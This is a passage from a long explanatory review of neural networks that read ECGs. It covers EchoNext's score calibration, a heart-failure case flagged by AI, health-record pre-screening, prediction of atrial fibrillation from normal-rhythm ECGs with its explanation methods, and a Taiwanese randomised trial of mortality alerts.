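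Otabor and colleagues also had to decide how to treat blanks in the ultrasound records. EchoNext's developers had counted a blank as no disease, and when they checked 50 charts for each condition, they found at most one error. In Boston, staff often left the field for a leaking aortic valve empty. The network's AUROC for this leak was 0.730 with blanks counted as healthy and 0.634 among patients whose field was filled in. Otabor and colleagues suggest reading the two as upper and lower bounds, since staff tend to grade a valve when they already suspect a leak.

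The network's scores for single conditions were far too high. The average score for aortic stenosis was 0.404, but only 5.1% of patients had it. All eleven average scores fell between 0.28 and 0.42, although the conditions ranged in frequency from 0.6% to 22.4% of patients. Giving every patient the average risk would have been more accurate than using the scores as probabilities. The scores were almost as inflated on the network's own test data from New York, so the problem was not specific to Boston. The composite score was well calibrated in both cities. In Boston it averaged 0.444, and 47.2% of patients had disease.

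Otabor and colleagues traced the inflation to the network's last layer. Each output has a starting value, which in a calibrated network would be low for a rare condition and higher for a common one. In EchoNext-Mini, all twelve starting values are close to zero, which corresponds to even odds, as if half of all patients had each condition. A waveform that gives the network almost no information about the aortic valve therefore gets a score near 0.5.

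The correction restores the missing starting odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Take a score of 0.40 for aortic stenosis and a prevalence of 5.4%, the share of patients with the condition in the New York data:

- log-odds of the score: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41
- log-odds of the prevalence: ln(0.054 ÷ 0.946) = −2.86
- sum: −3.27, which corresponds to odds of 0.038
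- corrected probability: 0.038 ÷ 1.038 = 3.7%

A score that looked like a 40% chance of a narrowed valve corresponds to an actual chance of about 4%, slightly below average. The same calculation works for any score and any starting prevalence.

| Score for aortic stenosis | Corrected, if 5.4% of patients have it | Corrected, if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.40 | 3.7% | 0.7% |
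| 0.50 | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 34% | 8% |

In the New York data, even a patient with a score of 0.90 is more likely than not to be free of the disease. The last column assumes that the network separates patients with the disease from those without it equally well in general practice, which nobody has shown.

Otabor and colleagues used the frequencies in the training data, which come with the network, so a hospital can make the correction without any scans of its own. In Boston, the correction brought the average score for aortic stenosis to within half a percentage point of the true frequency and left the AUROC unchanged.

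A doctor can use the composite without this step, but it matters how a hospital uses it. Otabor and colleagues credit EchoNext's developers with distinguishing two uses. As a safety net, the score prompts a scan for someone who would not otherwise get one. As a gatekeeper, it helps decide whether a patient whom a doctor has already referred gets a scan. A missed case does less harm with a safety net, because the patient is no worse off than under ordinary care unless the negative result reassures someone. EchoNext would be risky as a gatekeeper, because 17 of the 88 patients it cleared in the reader study had structural heart disease.

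Using the scores to decide who is scanned first is less drastic than using them to decide who is scanned at all. If Boston had been able to scan only a tenth of its patients, scanning those with the highest scores would have found 19.1% of the patients with disease, and 90% of the scans would have detected disease. Scanning a random tenth would have found 10%. Clinics do not choose patients at random, so the gain over current practice would be smaller. Chen and colleagues also favour using these networks to prioritise patients for scans, not to replace the scan.

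Other groups have used the public data to address a different weakness, which is that the scores come without an explanation. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) describes a model that adds up separate contributions from predictors a clinician can interpret, so a reader can see how much each one raised or lowered the total.

### Heart failure treated as asthma

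In February 2025, a 45-year-old man went to the emergency department of NewYork-Presbyterian Queens after four days of worsening breathlessness and coughing. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke in California. His heart was beating fast, his oxygen level was normal, and his lungs sounded quieter than normal. A blood marker of heart damage was slightly raised, and his chest X-ray looked normal. The doctors treated him for asthma with steroids and a drug that opens the airways, and sent him home when he felt better.

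The hospital was taking part in SAGE, a prospective trial of whether running EchoNext on emergency department ECGs improves the detection and care of structural heart disease. EchoNext classed him as high risk, and the team called him back a week later for an echocardiogram. His ejection fraction was 10%, and his mitral valve was leaking. Genetic testing found a rare variant in the LMNA gene, which can cause the heart to stretch and weaken and can lead to sudden death. He got worse despite heart failure drugs and needed a temporary mechanical pump and then, six months after the diagnosis, a heart transplant. His doctors and EchoNext's developers published the case in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. According to Medical Economics, Pathway Labs, the company that sells EchoNext, described the transplant as the first attributable to disease detection by AI.

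In *AI will beat your doctor*, the physician and commentator Prasad objects that ordinary care should have caught the problem, though he is glad that AI caught it and expects AI to surpass even great doctors soon. The patient was a smoker with new breathlessness, a raised marker of heart damage and an ECG that Prasad calls clearly abnormal, for which he refers readers to the cardiologist John Mandrola. Prasad thinks any one of these facts should worry a doctor, and that together they called for a full heart examination, including an echocardiogram. He also criticises the published report for not naming the marker or giving its value, and suspects, without offering evidence, that the notes of the physical examination are incomplete.

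Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, had already conceded part of this argument in a New York Times article, published in The Star as *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem*. She agreed that the ECG was abnormal and said that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an echocardiogram, but that the abnormality is easy to overlook in a busy emergency department. Pierre Elias, who led the development of EchoNext and founded Pathway Labs, replied that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning everyone who has one would "probably bankrupt healthcare". He added that nobody would expect to find such severe heart failure in an otherwise healthy 45-year-old with mild breathlessness.

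Elias is right that an abnormal ECG alone cannot justify a scan. But the doctors in Queens also had the symptoms and the blood marker, and they had to interpret all three together. Mehran's account seems the most accurate. It also weakens Elias's claim elsewhere that EchoNext finds conditions "that the human eye can't", because a person with time to look could have found enough on this patient's tracing to order the scan. EchoNext's advantage was that it analyzed his ECG within minutes, as it does every ECG in the hospital system, and its reading was not affected by workload or a presumed diagnosis of asthma.

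That is a real advantage, and the safety-net use worked as intended. But one case cannot show how often it works. NewYork-Presbyterian analyses nearly 500,000 ECGs a year with EchoNext, and EchoNext's developers had a strong incentive to publish the most dramatic success. A fair judgement would also need to count how many people were called back for a scan that turned out normal, and how many were cleared by EchoNext but later found to have heart failure. The case also doesn't show what would have happened without the network. A man with an ejection fraction of 10% might have died suddenly at home, or he might have returned to the emergency department within days and received the same diagnosis.

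EchoNext's flag also indicated only that some structural disease was likely. The echocardiogram identified a failing muscle and a leaking valve, and it took the genetic test to find a cause. Someone had to see the flag and bring the patient back. In EAGLE, clinicians were often unsure who should respond to an alert from an emergency department ECG, whereas SAGE had a research team to respond.

SAGE has not yet reported results. Shemesh, Poterucha and colleagues are studying how emergency patients and clinicians view EchoNext and what might prevent them from using it. In Montreal, a randomised trial called HEART-AI shows clinicians EchoNext's scores for some patients but not others. According to Veeva's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Interpretation*, the trial aims to help doctors decide whom to scan first and to shorten the time to diagnosis. US regulators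 have cleared EchoNext, and any doctor can use it free through the medical chatbot OpenEvidence.

### Using health records to choose whose ECG to screen

The emergency doctors in Queens had information from the symptoms and the blood test that the network lacked. Evangelos Oikonomou and his collaborators at Yale have tried to supply some context automatically. Their system, TARGET-AI, uses a patient's health record to decide whether to run the network on the ECG. In MLO's *Balancing AI usage in healthcare* (2026), Oikonomou says he hopes health systems will use it to decide when and how to deploy AI.

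*TARGET-AI* describes a two-stage screening method. The first stage uses a model trained on 118 million coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from the records of 159,322 people. The model condenses each person's history into a list of numbers, which is used to pick out those at high risk. A second model, trained on 754,533 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, then screens the ECGs of the people selected. The first stage therefore estimates the pretest probability, and the second reads an ECG only when that probability is high enough for a positive result to be useful.

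The researchers tested the system on 5,198 people referred for a first echocardiogram. Compared with screening everyone, it reduced false positives by a median of 87.8% and raised the F1 score by a median of 0.25 across the types of structural disease. In 33,518 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British study, false positives fell by 61.7% and sensitivity held steady.

A system that screens fewer people will raise fewer false alarms, but it may also miss more patients, and the F1 score does not show how many. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have a disease, and a network detects it with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. If the network screens everyone, it misses 40 patients. If a filter first uses health records to select 2,000 people, including 140 of the 200 patients, the combined system misses 88, yet its F1 score is higher, at about 0.38 instead of 0.17.

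| | Screen everyone | Screen 2,000 chosen from records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 112 |
| False flags | 1,470 | 279 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 29% |
| People with the disease and no flag | 40 | 88 |
| F1 score | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The filter doubles the F1 score but misses more than twice as many patients. A hospital with few ultrasound appointments might still prefer it, because it would find 112 patients with 391 scans instead of 160 with 1,630. The steady sensitivity among the British volunteers suggests that TARGET-AI misses fewer patients than the filter in this example. But both tests looked back at people who had already been scanned, and the volunteers were scanned for a research study, so neither test shows how the filter would work in routine hospital care.

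Coded records also contain less information about people who have rarely been ill or seen a doctor. Elias described the man in Queens as otherwise healthy, and a filter that relied on past diagnoses and prescriptions might have excluded him from screening as too low a risk. The most important context was that he had become short of breath four days earlier, and a filter would need that information before the network could analyse his ECG.

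## Predicting atrial fibrillation from a normal-looking ECG: what the network responds to

EchoNext and the Mayo network for weak pumping estimate what a heart scan would show now. In 2019 the Mayo Clinic group reported a network that uses ten seconds of normal rhythm to estimate whether a patient has atrial fibrillation at other times. Many patients go in and out of atrial fibrillation without feeling it, and a stroke may be the first sign. Paul Friedman, one of the developers, compared the task to telling from today's sea that there were big waves yesterday, according to Healio's *AI may identify AF in patients during normal sinus rhythm* (2019).

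A cardiologist cannot check the network's estimate by eye, because the tracing looks normal. How much to trust the estimate depends partly on what in the tracing affects it, and researchers have not settled that question.

### The 2019 network

Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, took their labels from Mayo's archive, where trained staff had checked the rhythm on each ECG. A patient counted as positive if at least one ECG showed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, and as negative if no ECG did and the medical record contained no such diagnosis. For positive patients, they used normal-rhythm ECGs recorded no earlier than 31 days before the first abnormal one, because they assumed the atria had already changed by then.

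The network takes in eight leads, since the other four can be calculated from them. Residual blocks like those in the Stanford rhythm network process each lead separately, and a final convolutional layer combines them. The researchers trained it on 454,789 ECGs from 126,526 patients and tested it on one ECG from each of 36,280 other patients, of whom 3,051 (8.4%) had recorded atrial fibrillation. The AUROC was 0.87, the sensitivity 79.0% and the specificity 79.5%.

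At those rates the network flagged about 9,200 of the test patients, and about 2,400 of them (26%) had recorded atrial fibrillation. In a population where 2% have it, the same rates would give a positive predictive value of about 7%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because patients labelled negative could have had atrial fibrillation that nobody recorded.

The timing of the ECGs limits the conclusions the result supports. More than half of the positive patients' test ECGs came within a week of the ECG that showed atrial fibrillation, some before it and some after. A later review, *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021), describes the network as detecting nearly concurrent atrial fibrillation, not as predicting long-term risk.

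### Choosing whom to monitor

The Mayo group next tried the score on people with no known atrial fibrillation. According to *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, the 2022 study was not randomised and enrolled 1,003 patients with at least one risk factor for stroke. The network scored their ECGs, and they then wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 patients with high scores (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 with low scores (1.6%).

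The researchers also compared these patients with others under usual care over a median of 9.9 months.

| Score | Diagnosed under usual care | Diagnosed with AI-guided screening | Additional diagnoses per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.6% | 10.6% | 7.0 |
| Low | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Screening roughly tripled the diagnoses in both groups, as one would expect from giving people a monitor, whatever their score. The score's contribution is the difference between the rows, since monitors found atrial fibrillation far more often in patients with high scores than in patients with low scores. A clinic with few monitors could use the score to decide who gets one, although the study does not show whether sorting the same patients by age would have worked as well.

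A high score does not justify treatment. Attia and colleagues note that, in large trials, giving anticoagulants to everyone with an unexplained stroke brought no benefit and increased bleeding. Doctors therefore need to record the abnormal rhythm before they prescribe anticoagulants. Even then, a few minutes of atrial fibrillation that only a monitor would have found may not call for the drug. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a 2026 review, describes the value of treating such cases as still debated.

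### Scarred atria or an older patient

The developers proposed a physiological explanation. Before atrial fibrillation begins, the atria often enlarge and scar tissue forms between their muscle cells. The impulse then takes longer to cross the atria and follows a more broken path, which lengthens and fragments the P wave. The left atrium depolarises last, so disease there should mostly affect the end of the P wave. Attia and colleagues add that a pouch of the left atrium can keep fibrillating while the ECG shows normal rhythm, which one study found in nearly a quarter of its patients. This might leave ripples in the ECG too small for a reader to notice.

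The rival explanation is that the score largely tracks age, sex and other illness. Atrial fibrillation is much more common in old people, and networks can estimate a person's age from an ECG. They can also identify sex, which cardiologists can hardly do. In *Decoding 2.3 million ECGs*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified sex with an AUROC of 0.964, falling from 0.979 in people under 45 to 0.914 in those aged 75 or over. Their network also recognised high blood pressure, a risk factor for atrial fibrillation, with an AUROC of 0.839. The waveform does not reveal every trait, however. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* reports networks that estimated age, sex and body mass index well but did poorly on blood type.

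Siontis and colleagues, who include the network's developers, say they do not know which features it uses. They think it probably combines known signs of risk, such as thickened heart muscle and extra atrial beats, with signs nobody has identified. They also think the ECG carries information about a patient's clinical risk factors.

Melzi, Tolosana and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing artificial intelligence systems for the prediction of atrial fibrillation*, tested how much age matters. They used ECGs from a Madrid hospital, keeping the same patients with atrial fibrillation (median age 82.5 in the test) and changing the comparison group.

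| Comparison patients | AUROC, ECG only | AUROC, ECG with age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Young (median age 53) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Random (median age 64) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Matched for age | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The AUROC of the network that received only the ECG changed by 0.15 depending on the choice of comparison patients. Its errors were also related to age. In the matched test, the patients with atrial fibrillation whom it missed averaged 74 years, and the healthy patients it wrongly flagged averaged 82. A much simpler regression model did nearly as well with random comparison patients (AUROC 0.86) but fell further behind with age-matched ones (0.71).

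*Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review of 19 studies by Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026), reports a similar drop. Hygrell and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.80 in a mixed-age group and 0.62 among people of nearly the same age. Limited training data may explain part of that drop. In *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation*, Dupulthys, Dujardin and colleagues (2023) matched patients for age and sex before training a single-lead network, which reached an AUROC of 0.74.

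Age therefore accounts for a good part of the reported accuracy but not all of it. The best evidence for the physiological explanation comes from a network trained without any diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. In *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026) trained it to estimate left atrial size from an ECG, using magnetic resonance scans of 21,749 British volunteers as the reference standard. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the scan measurements (0.50 for volume).

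The volume estimates nevertheless predicted who would develop atrial fibrillation. After adjustment for age, sex, blood pressure, diabetes and earlier heart disease, each standard deviation increase in estimated volume was associated with a 37% higher rate of new atrial fibrillation in the British volunteers, and 34% and 41% higher rates in two American cohorts. In the American cohorts, the estimates also predicted strokes caused by clots from the heart but not strokes from diseased arteries. A measure of general ill health would probably have predicted both kinds.

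Neither account fits every network. Sato, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood*, ran a commercial Japanese device on normal-rhythm ECGs from 104 patients known to have atrial fibrillation. The device placed 36 of them in its two lower likelihood categories. These patients did not differ significantly from the others in age, left atrial size or the amount of scarred atrium that doctors found during treatment. High blood pressure was more common among them (81% against 51%), even though it raises the risk of atrial fibrillation. All 104 patients were ill enough to need a procedure, so the range of disease was narrow, but the device evidently responds to something other than age or visible scarring.

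### Simple risk scores

Doctors can also estimate risk without a network, using the CHARGE-AF score, which is based on factors such as age, height, weight, blood pressure, smoking and earlier heart disease. In the studies that Mrak and colleagues review, networks mostly matched it. One network predicted atrial fibrillation over 14 years with an AUROC of 0.69, about the same as CHARGE-AF, and the two together reached 0.72. Another scored between 0.71 and 0.82 in different groups, also close to CHARGE-AF, and between 0.75 and 0.84 when combined with it. A third did better than CHARGE-AF. The gain from combining them means that the ECG and the clinical score each hold some information that the other lacks.

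The network did worse when Matsuo, Sobue and colleagues (2026) tested the same brand of device as Sato and colleagues on 665 outpatients at two Japanese heart centres (*AI-ECG Risk Stratification for Atrial Fibrillation*). Its AUROC was 0.64 at one centre and 0.69 at the other, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score that doctors add up from age, sex and a few past illnesses to estimate stroke risk. Adding the network's output to clinical scores barely changed how patients were sorted. The researchers also report combined models with a perfect AUROC of 1.00, which suggests that information about the diagnosis leaked into the inputs, so the figures for each score alone are more reliable.

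Results from general screening favour the ECG a little more. In *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, 362 people attending health examinations in Shimizu, Japan, wore a monitor for a week. The AI risk categories separated people with atrial fibrillation from the rest better than a simple stroke score did, but only 11 people had it. The higher-risk group also included people whose first ECG was not in normal rhythm, and excluding them left no statistically significant difference between the groups.

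### How the explanation methods work

Researchers might be able to choose between the two accounts if they knew which features of the tracing raise the score. They usually try to identify these features with one of three methods.

A heat map colours the parts of a tracing that affected the score. Lu and colleagues use a common version based on gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. The calculation has five steps:

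1. Run the ECG through the network and keep the rows of numbers that its filters produce, one row per filter.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score for every number in those rows.
3. Average the gradients in each row to get one weight per filter.
4. Multiply each row by its weight, add the rows together and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Stretch the result to the length of the ECG and colour the tracing with it.

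In symbols, if A₁(t) is the first filter's output at time t and w₁ is its weight, then:

heat(t) = the larger of 0 and w₁A₁(t) + w₂A₂(t) + …

Take a network with two filters and a beat divided into three parts:

| | P wave | QRS complex | T wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 (weight 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter 2 (weight −0.2) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Heat map | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

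The map would colour only the P wave and would not show that the QRS complex lowered the score. It also cannot be sharper than the rows it comes from. The last layer of the Stanford rhythm network has one value for every 1.28 seconds, which is longer than most heartbeats, so a map from that layer could not separate a P wave from a T wave. Lu and colleagues designed their network to keep rows half as long as the recording, which allows much finer maps.

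LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the network's interior. The researcher cuts the tracing into segments, makes many copies with different segments blanked out, and runs the network on each copy. A simple weighted sum is then fitted to the results. Suppose the score is 0.80 for the whole tracing, 0.50 without the P wave, 0.75 without the T wave and 0.45 without either. The sum that fits is:

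score = 0.45 + 0.30 (if the P wave is present) + 0.05 (if the T wave is present)

By LIME's measure, the P wave matters six times as much as the T wave for this patient. LIME measures how the network's score changes when segments of the tracing are removed. But a heartbeat without a P wave is unlike a normal-rhythm ECG, and a network may respond oddly to tracings unlike any in its training data. The result can also change with how the researcher divides the tracing into segments.

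Factor models use a different network design, in which an encoder compresses an average heartbeat into perhaps twenty numbers, called factors, and a decoder redraws the beat from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing, so the factors come to represent the main ways heartbeats differ. A researcher can then increase one factor while holding the others fixed and see how the redrawn beat changes. One factor might stretch the P wave, while another flattens the T wave. A simple regression on the factors makes the prediction, so a reader can see how much each one adds.

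A heat map can mark the P wave, but a factor model can also establish the direction of an effect, such as a longer P wave raising the score. This method loses detail, because an average beat leaves out uneven spacing between beats, and twenty numbers may not preserve the tiny ripples that Attia and colleagues suspect.

### What tests of the explanations have found

Researchers can check a heat map by removing the part of the ECG it highlights. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, a network identified sex with 89% accuracy, and its heat maps highlighted the QRS complex. Blanking out the QRS complex drastically reduced the accuracy, while blanking out the P wave hardly changed it, so the maps had highlighted the right location. A regression on measurements of the highlighted features reached only 73%, so much of what the network used in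 the QRS complex remained unexplained.

Maps from different networks do not always highlight the same features. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*, the sex classifier's maps highlighted the T wave for women. Maps also differ between networks for atrial fibrillation. Mrak and colleagues report that when a Belgian group tested the Mayo network, its maps highlighted the end of the P wave, as the physiological account predicts. They also report that another method, applied to another network, highlighted the T wave, the ST segment and the P wave. One map therefore cannot establish which feature the disease changes. These comparisons are not strict tests of stability, though, because the networks differed as well as the methods, and networks may reach the same answer from different parts of a tracing.

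Hughes, Olgin and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for ECGs*, applied LIME to a network that assigns 38 ordinary ECG diagnoses. In many cases, LIME highlighted the segments that cardiologists would use. This is reassuring for diagnoses whose signs are already known, but there are no agreed signs of atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking tracing to compare with the highlighted segments.

Even a stable and correct map could not settle the dispute about age. In *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms*, a 2026 study, the maps of a network that estimates age were brightest on the P wave and the short segment after it, especially in lead V1. We would therefore expect the atrial fibrillation network to highlight the P wave under either account. *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality* notes that such maps show which regions a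 model is sensitive to, but not why.

ECG measurements can help show what the networks respond to when maps cannot. According to *Using explainable AI to investigate electrocardiogram changes during healthy aging*, the P wave appears to get smaller and shorter as healthy people age. Mrak and colleagues report that people with high scores for atrial fibrillation tend to have longer and larger P waves. This suggests that the networks respond to more than healthy ageing, though the two findings come from different populations.

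There is little evidence that explanations help clinicians. Highlighting did not significantly help the German physicians, but learning six named criteria from a network helped cardiologists spot weak pumping. Findings that a reader can learn and measure may therefore be more useful than highlighted regions.

### Device, site and treatment

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. ECG machines are one source of such features. The sorting of printed ECGs by filter setting and page layout was probably an example of shortcut learning. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that a network's performance can drop catastrophically when hospitals with different ECG machines adopt it without first standardising the signal.

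Brody and colleagues found traces of the site in the second-to-last layer of their own network, where participants in one American cohort, recruited around 1990, formed a largely separate cluster. Age did not explain the separation. Among people aged 70 to 75, the distance between this cohort and the others was almost four times the distance between British groups ten years apart in age. The predictions still held in that cohort, so the network had not simply learned to recognise the study. But a network trained on a mixture of sites with different rates of disease could use this information.

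It is harder to rule out that the network responds to treatment. Siontis and colleagues describe a network that estimated the blood level of dofetilide, a drug for atrial fibrillation, from the ECGs of 42 patients. Its estimates correlated with the measured levels at 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the corrected QT interval. A network can therefore detect a drug that doctors give because of the disease. Attia and colleagues do not list such drugs among their exclusions, and many of their positive ECGs came after the first recorded episode. When they used only the first normal ECG after that episode, the AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Recent atrial fibrillation may have left stronger marks on the atria, or some patients may have started treatment.

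Two results suggest that drugs are not the main explanation. The patients in the 2022 monitoring study had no known atrial fibrillation, so doctors had no reason to treat them for it, yet the score still sorted them by risk. Melzi and colleagues tested only ECGs recorded between two months and one week before the first recorded episode. They excluded the final week because patients may then be in hospital after surgery or with another illness that itself triggers atrial fibrillation.

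The labels can also carry a bias that changing the signal would not remove. Brody and colleagues point out that whether a person is diagnosed depends on symptoms, on how long the episodes last and on characteristics such as race that have little to do with biological risk. A network trained on diagnoses therefore learns partly who gets diagnosed. Training on heart scans, as Brody and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

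### Whether the mechanism matters

Defenders of the Mayo network can reply that a score that reliably predicts the disease is useful to doctors before anyone knows how it works. Attia and colleagues compare the score to glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over time and can reveal diabetes in a patient whose sugar is normal on the day. If the score is used only to choose who wears a monitor, the monitor checks every positive result, and a patient flagged because of age or high blood pressure suffers little more than a few weeks of inconvenience.

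This is a good reply for the people the network flags, but the people it clears get no monitor. The Japanese device gave lower ratings to about a third of patients who had the disease, so a clinic that relies on low scores needs to know that they are reliable in its own patients.

What the network responds to matters most when it is used on a different patient population. A score that depends heavily on age will look excellent in a hospital that treats people from 20 to 95 but do little in a programme that invites everyone at 75, where a screening test would be most useful. Mrak and colleagues cite a low-risk group in which recalibration largely corrected inflated probabilities but left the AUROC at 0.62.

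Knowing what the score depends on would help a hospital predict where it will perform worse. Developers can answer that they need only test the score in each new group, and some of those tests have gone well. The Mayo network kept its AUROC of 0.87 in Belgium. The Japanese device, however, had an AUROC of 0.80 at outside hospitals in its developers' study but only 0.64 and 0.69 in Matsuo and colleagues' patients, and testing showed this drop only after the device was on the market. Mrak and colleagues found no randomised trial showing that these scores benefit patients. They expect DEEP-AF, now under way, to clarify whether identifying people at risk early leads doctors to find more atrial fibrillation.

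## A mortality alert tested in Taiwan: benefit without a diagnosis

No randomised trial has yet shown a benefit from the atrial fibrillation scores, but a randomised trial of a different ECG network found fewer deaths. The network estimates a patient's risk of dying from any cause and does not name a disease. Researchers at the National Defense Medical Center in Taipei ran both this trial and the inpatient trial of alerts for a weak heart muscle.

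### A score trained on deaths

The network is convolutional, like most of those already described. The researchers trained it on about 450,000 twelve-lead ECGs from 210,000 patients, with records of who had died and when. A network of this kind learns to rank patients. For each death in the training data, the usual method compares the score of the patient who died with the scores of everyone who was still alive just before. Each score s becomes a weight, eˢ, and the penalty for that death is:

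penalty = −ln (weight of the patient who died ÷ total weight of everyone still alive just before)

Suppose three patients have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. The penalty is 0.41 if the patient with the highest score dies first and 2.41 if the patient with the lowest score does. Training lowers the total penalty, so people who die early end up with higher scores. The formula does not include the cause of death, so a death from pneumonia counts the same as a death from a heart attack.

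The software then ranks each new score against those of an earlier group of patients and flags any score above the 95th percentile. Patients in hospital are sicker than that earlier group, so it flagged about 9% of them in the trial.

The network predicts death better in Taiwan than in Brazil. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review by the same group, reports an AUROC for death within a year of 0.89 at the hospital where the network was developed and 0.86 in a second set of Taiwanese patients. The AUROC was about 0.69 in two Brazilian datasets, but those patients were followed for two and five years, which makes prediction harder, so the change of country may explain only part of the drop.

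### The trial

Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, reported a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals. The patients were adults, with an average age of 61, who had an ECG in an emergency or inpatient department. They were randomly assigned to a group whose doctors would receive alerts (8,001 patients) or to usual care (7,964).

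Unlike EAGLE, which randomised whole care teams, this trial randomised patients, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups. If the alerts made doctors more watchful with their usual-care patients too, the measured benefit would be smaller than the true benefit. The doctors in Taiwan also knew which patients had alerts, but this could hardly have biased the count of deaths.

When the network flagged a patient in the alert group, the doctor received a text message within minutes. The message warned of a high risk of death and asked the doctor to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions" (Iapoce, 2024, *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*). It included a link to the ECG and the network's prediction. Doctors received no message about low-risk results but could look them up in the patient's record.

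The table gives deaths within 90 days. The figures for flagged patients come from the group's conference abstract, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality* (Lin, Lin and Liu). Subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for unflagged patients. The hazard ratio compares the two groups' death rates over the whole period, and 1 would mean no difference.

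| | Alerts | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% of 8,001 | 4.3% of 7,964 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Flagged patients | 16.0% of 709 | 23.0% of 688 | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Flagged patients, cardiac deaths only | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |
| Unflagged patients | about 2.4% of 7,292 | about 2.5% of 7,276 | not given |

These percentages correspond to about 54 fewer deaths in the alert group, 45 of them among flagged patients. A real effect should appear in flagged patients, since the doctors received messages only about them. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance.

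The overall result is only just statistically significant. By a rough calculation, seven or eight more deaths in the alert group would have made it non-significant. The estimated fall in cardiac deaths is large but imprecise, because it compares one or two deaths with about 16. Its confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction.

As far as the record shows, the researchers kept to the main outcome they had registered. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry lists it as death from any cause within 90 days. But in its trial of weak-heart alerts, the same group changed the main outcome early on and updated the registry only after enrolment had ended.

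Few trials of medical AI measure deaths. When he wrote *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, and none had mortality as its main target. Most measured intermediate results, such as whether a doctor found a polyp. Topol compares the alert's benefit, seven lives saved per 100 flagged patients, with that of the most effective medical treatments. The comparison applies only to flagged patients, because the benefit across everyone who had an ECG was 0.7 lives per 100. A reduction of almost a third in deaths from all causes is unusually large for one text message, which is a good reason to want a second trial.

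### What doctors did after an alert

Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than flagged patients under usual care. Chin Lin, who led the study, told the American Heart Association's news service that the researchers had asked doctors to take the alert seriously and decide on the best care themselves (Merschel's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*). The researchers' later review mentions "tailored clinical recommendations", but the message that Iapoce quotes contains none.

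Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, found higher spending on medication and intensive care in the alert group, reflecting the change in care. The total cost was $6,204 per patient, compared with $5,803 under usual care. The difference amounts to about $59,500 for each death averted, with a confidence interval from a small saving to $385,950. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a 2026 review, calls the estimate favourable but the conclusion tentative.

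Suppose an alert arrives about a 74-year-old woman who broke her hip two days ago. Her doctor knows she is more likely to die than most patients on the ward, but not why. She may have an infection, a clot in her lungs, internal bleeding or a heart attack without chest pain. Each needs a different treatment, and the blood thinners that help with a clot could kill her if she is bleeding. The doctor still has to examine her, order tests and make the diagnosis, but the alert affects when and how urgently this happens.

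A high risk of death also doesn't mean that treatment can prevent the death. Among the usual-care patients, those the network flagged were more likely to die of cancer, and some people with advanced cancer do not want intensive care. The score cannot distinguish these patients from those whom close monitoring would save.

### Hidden disease or extra attention

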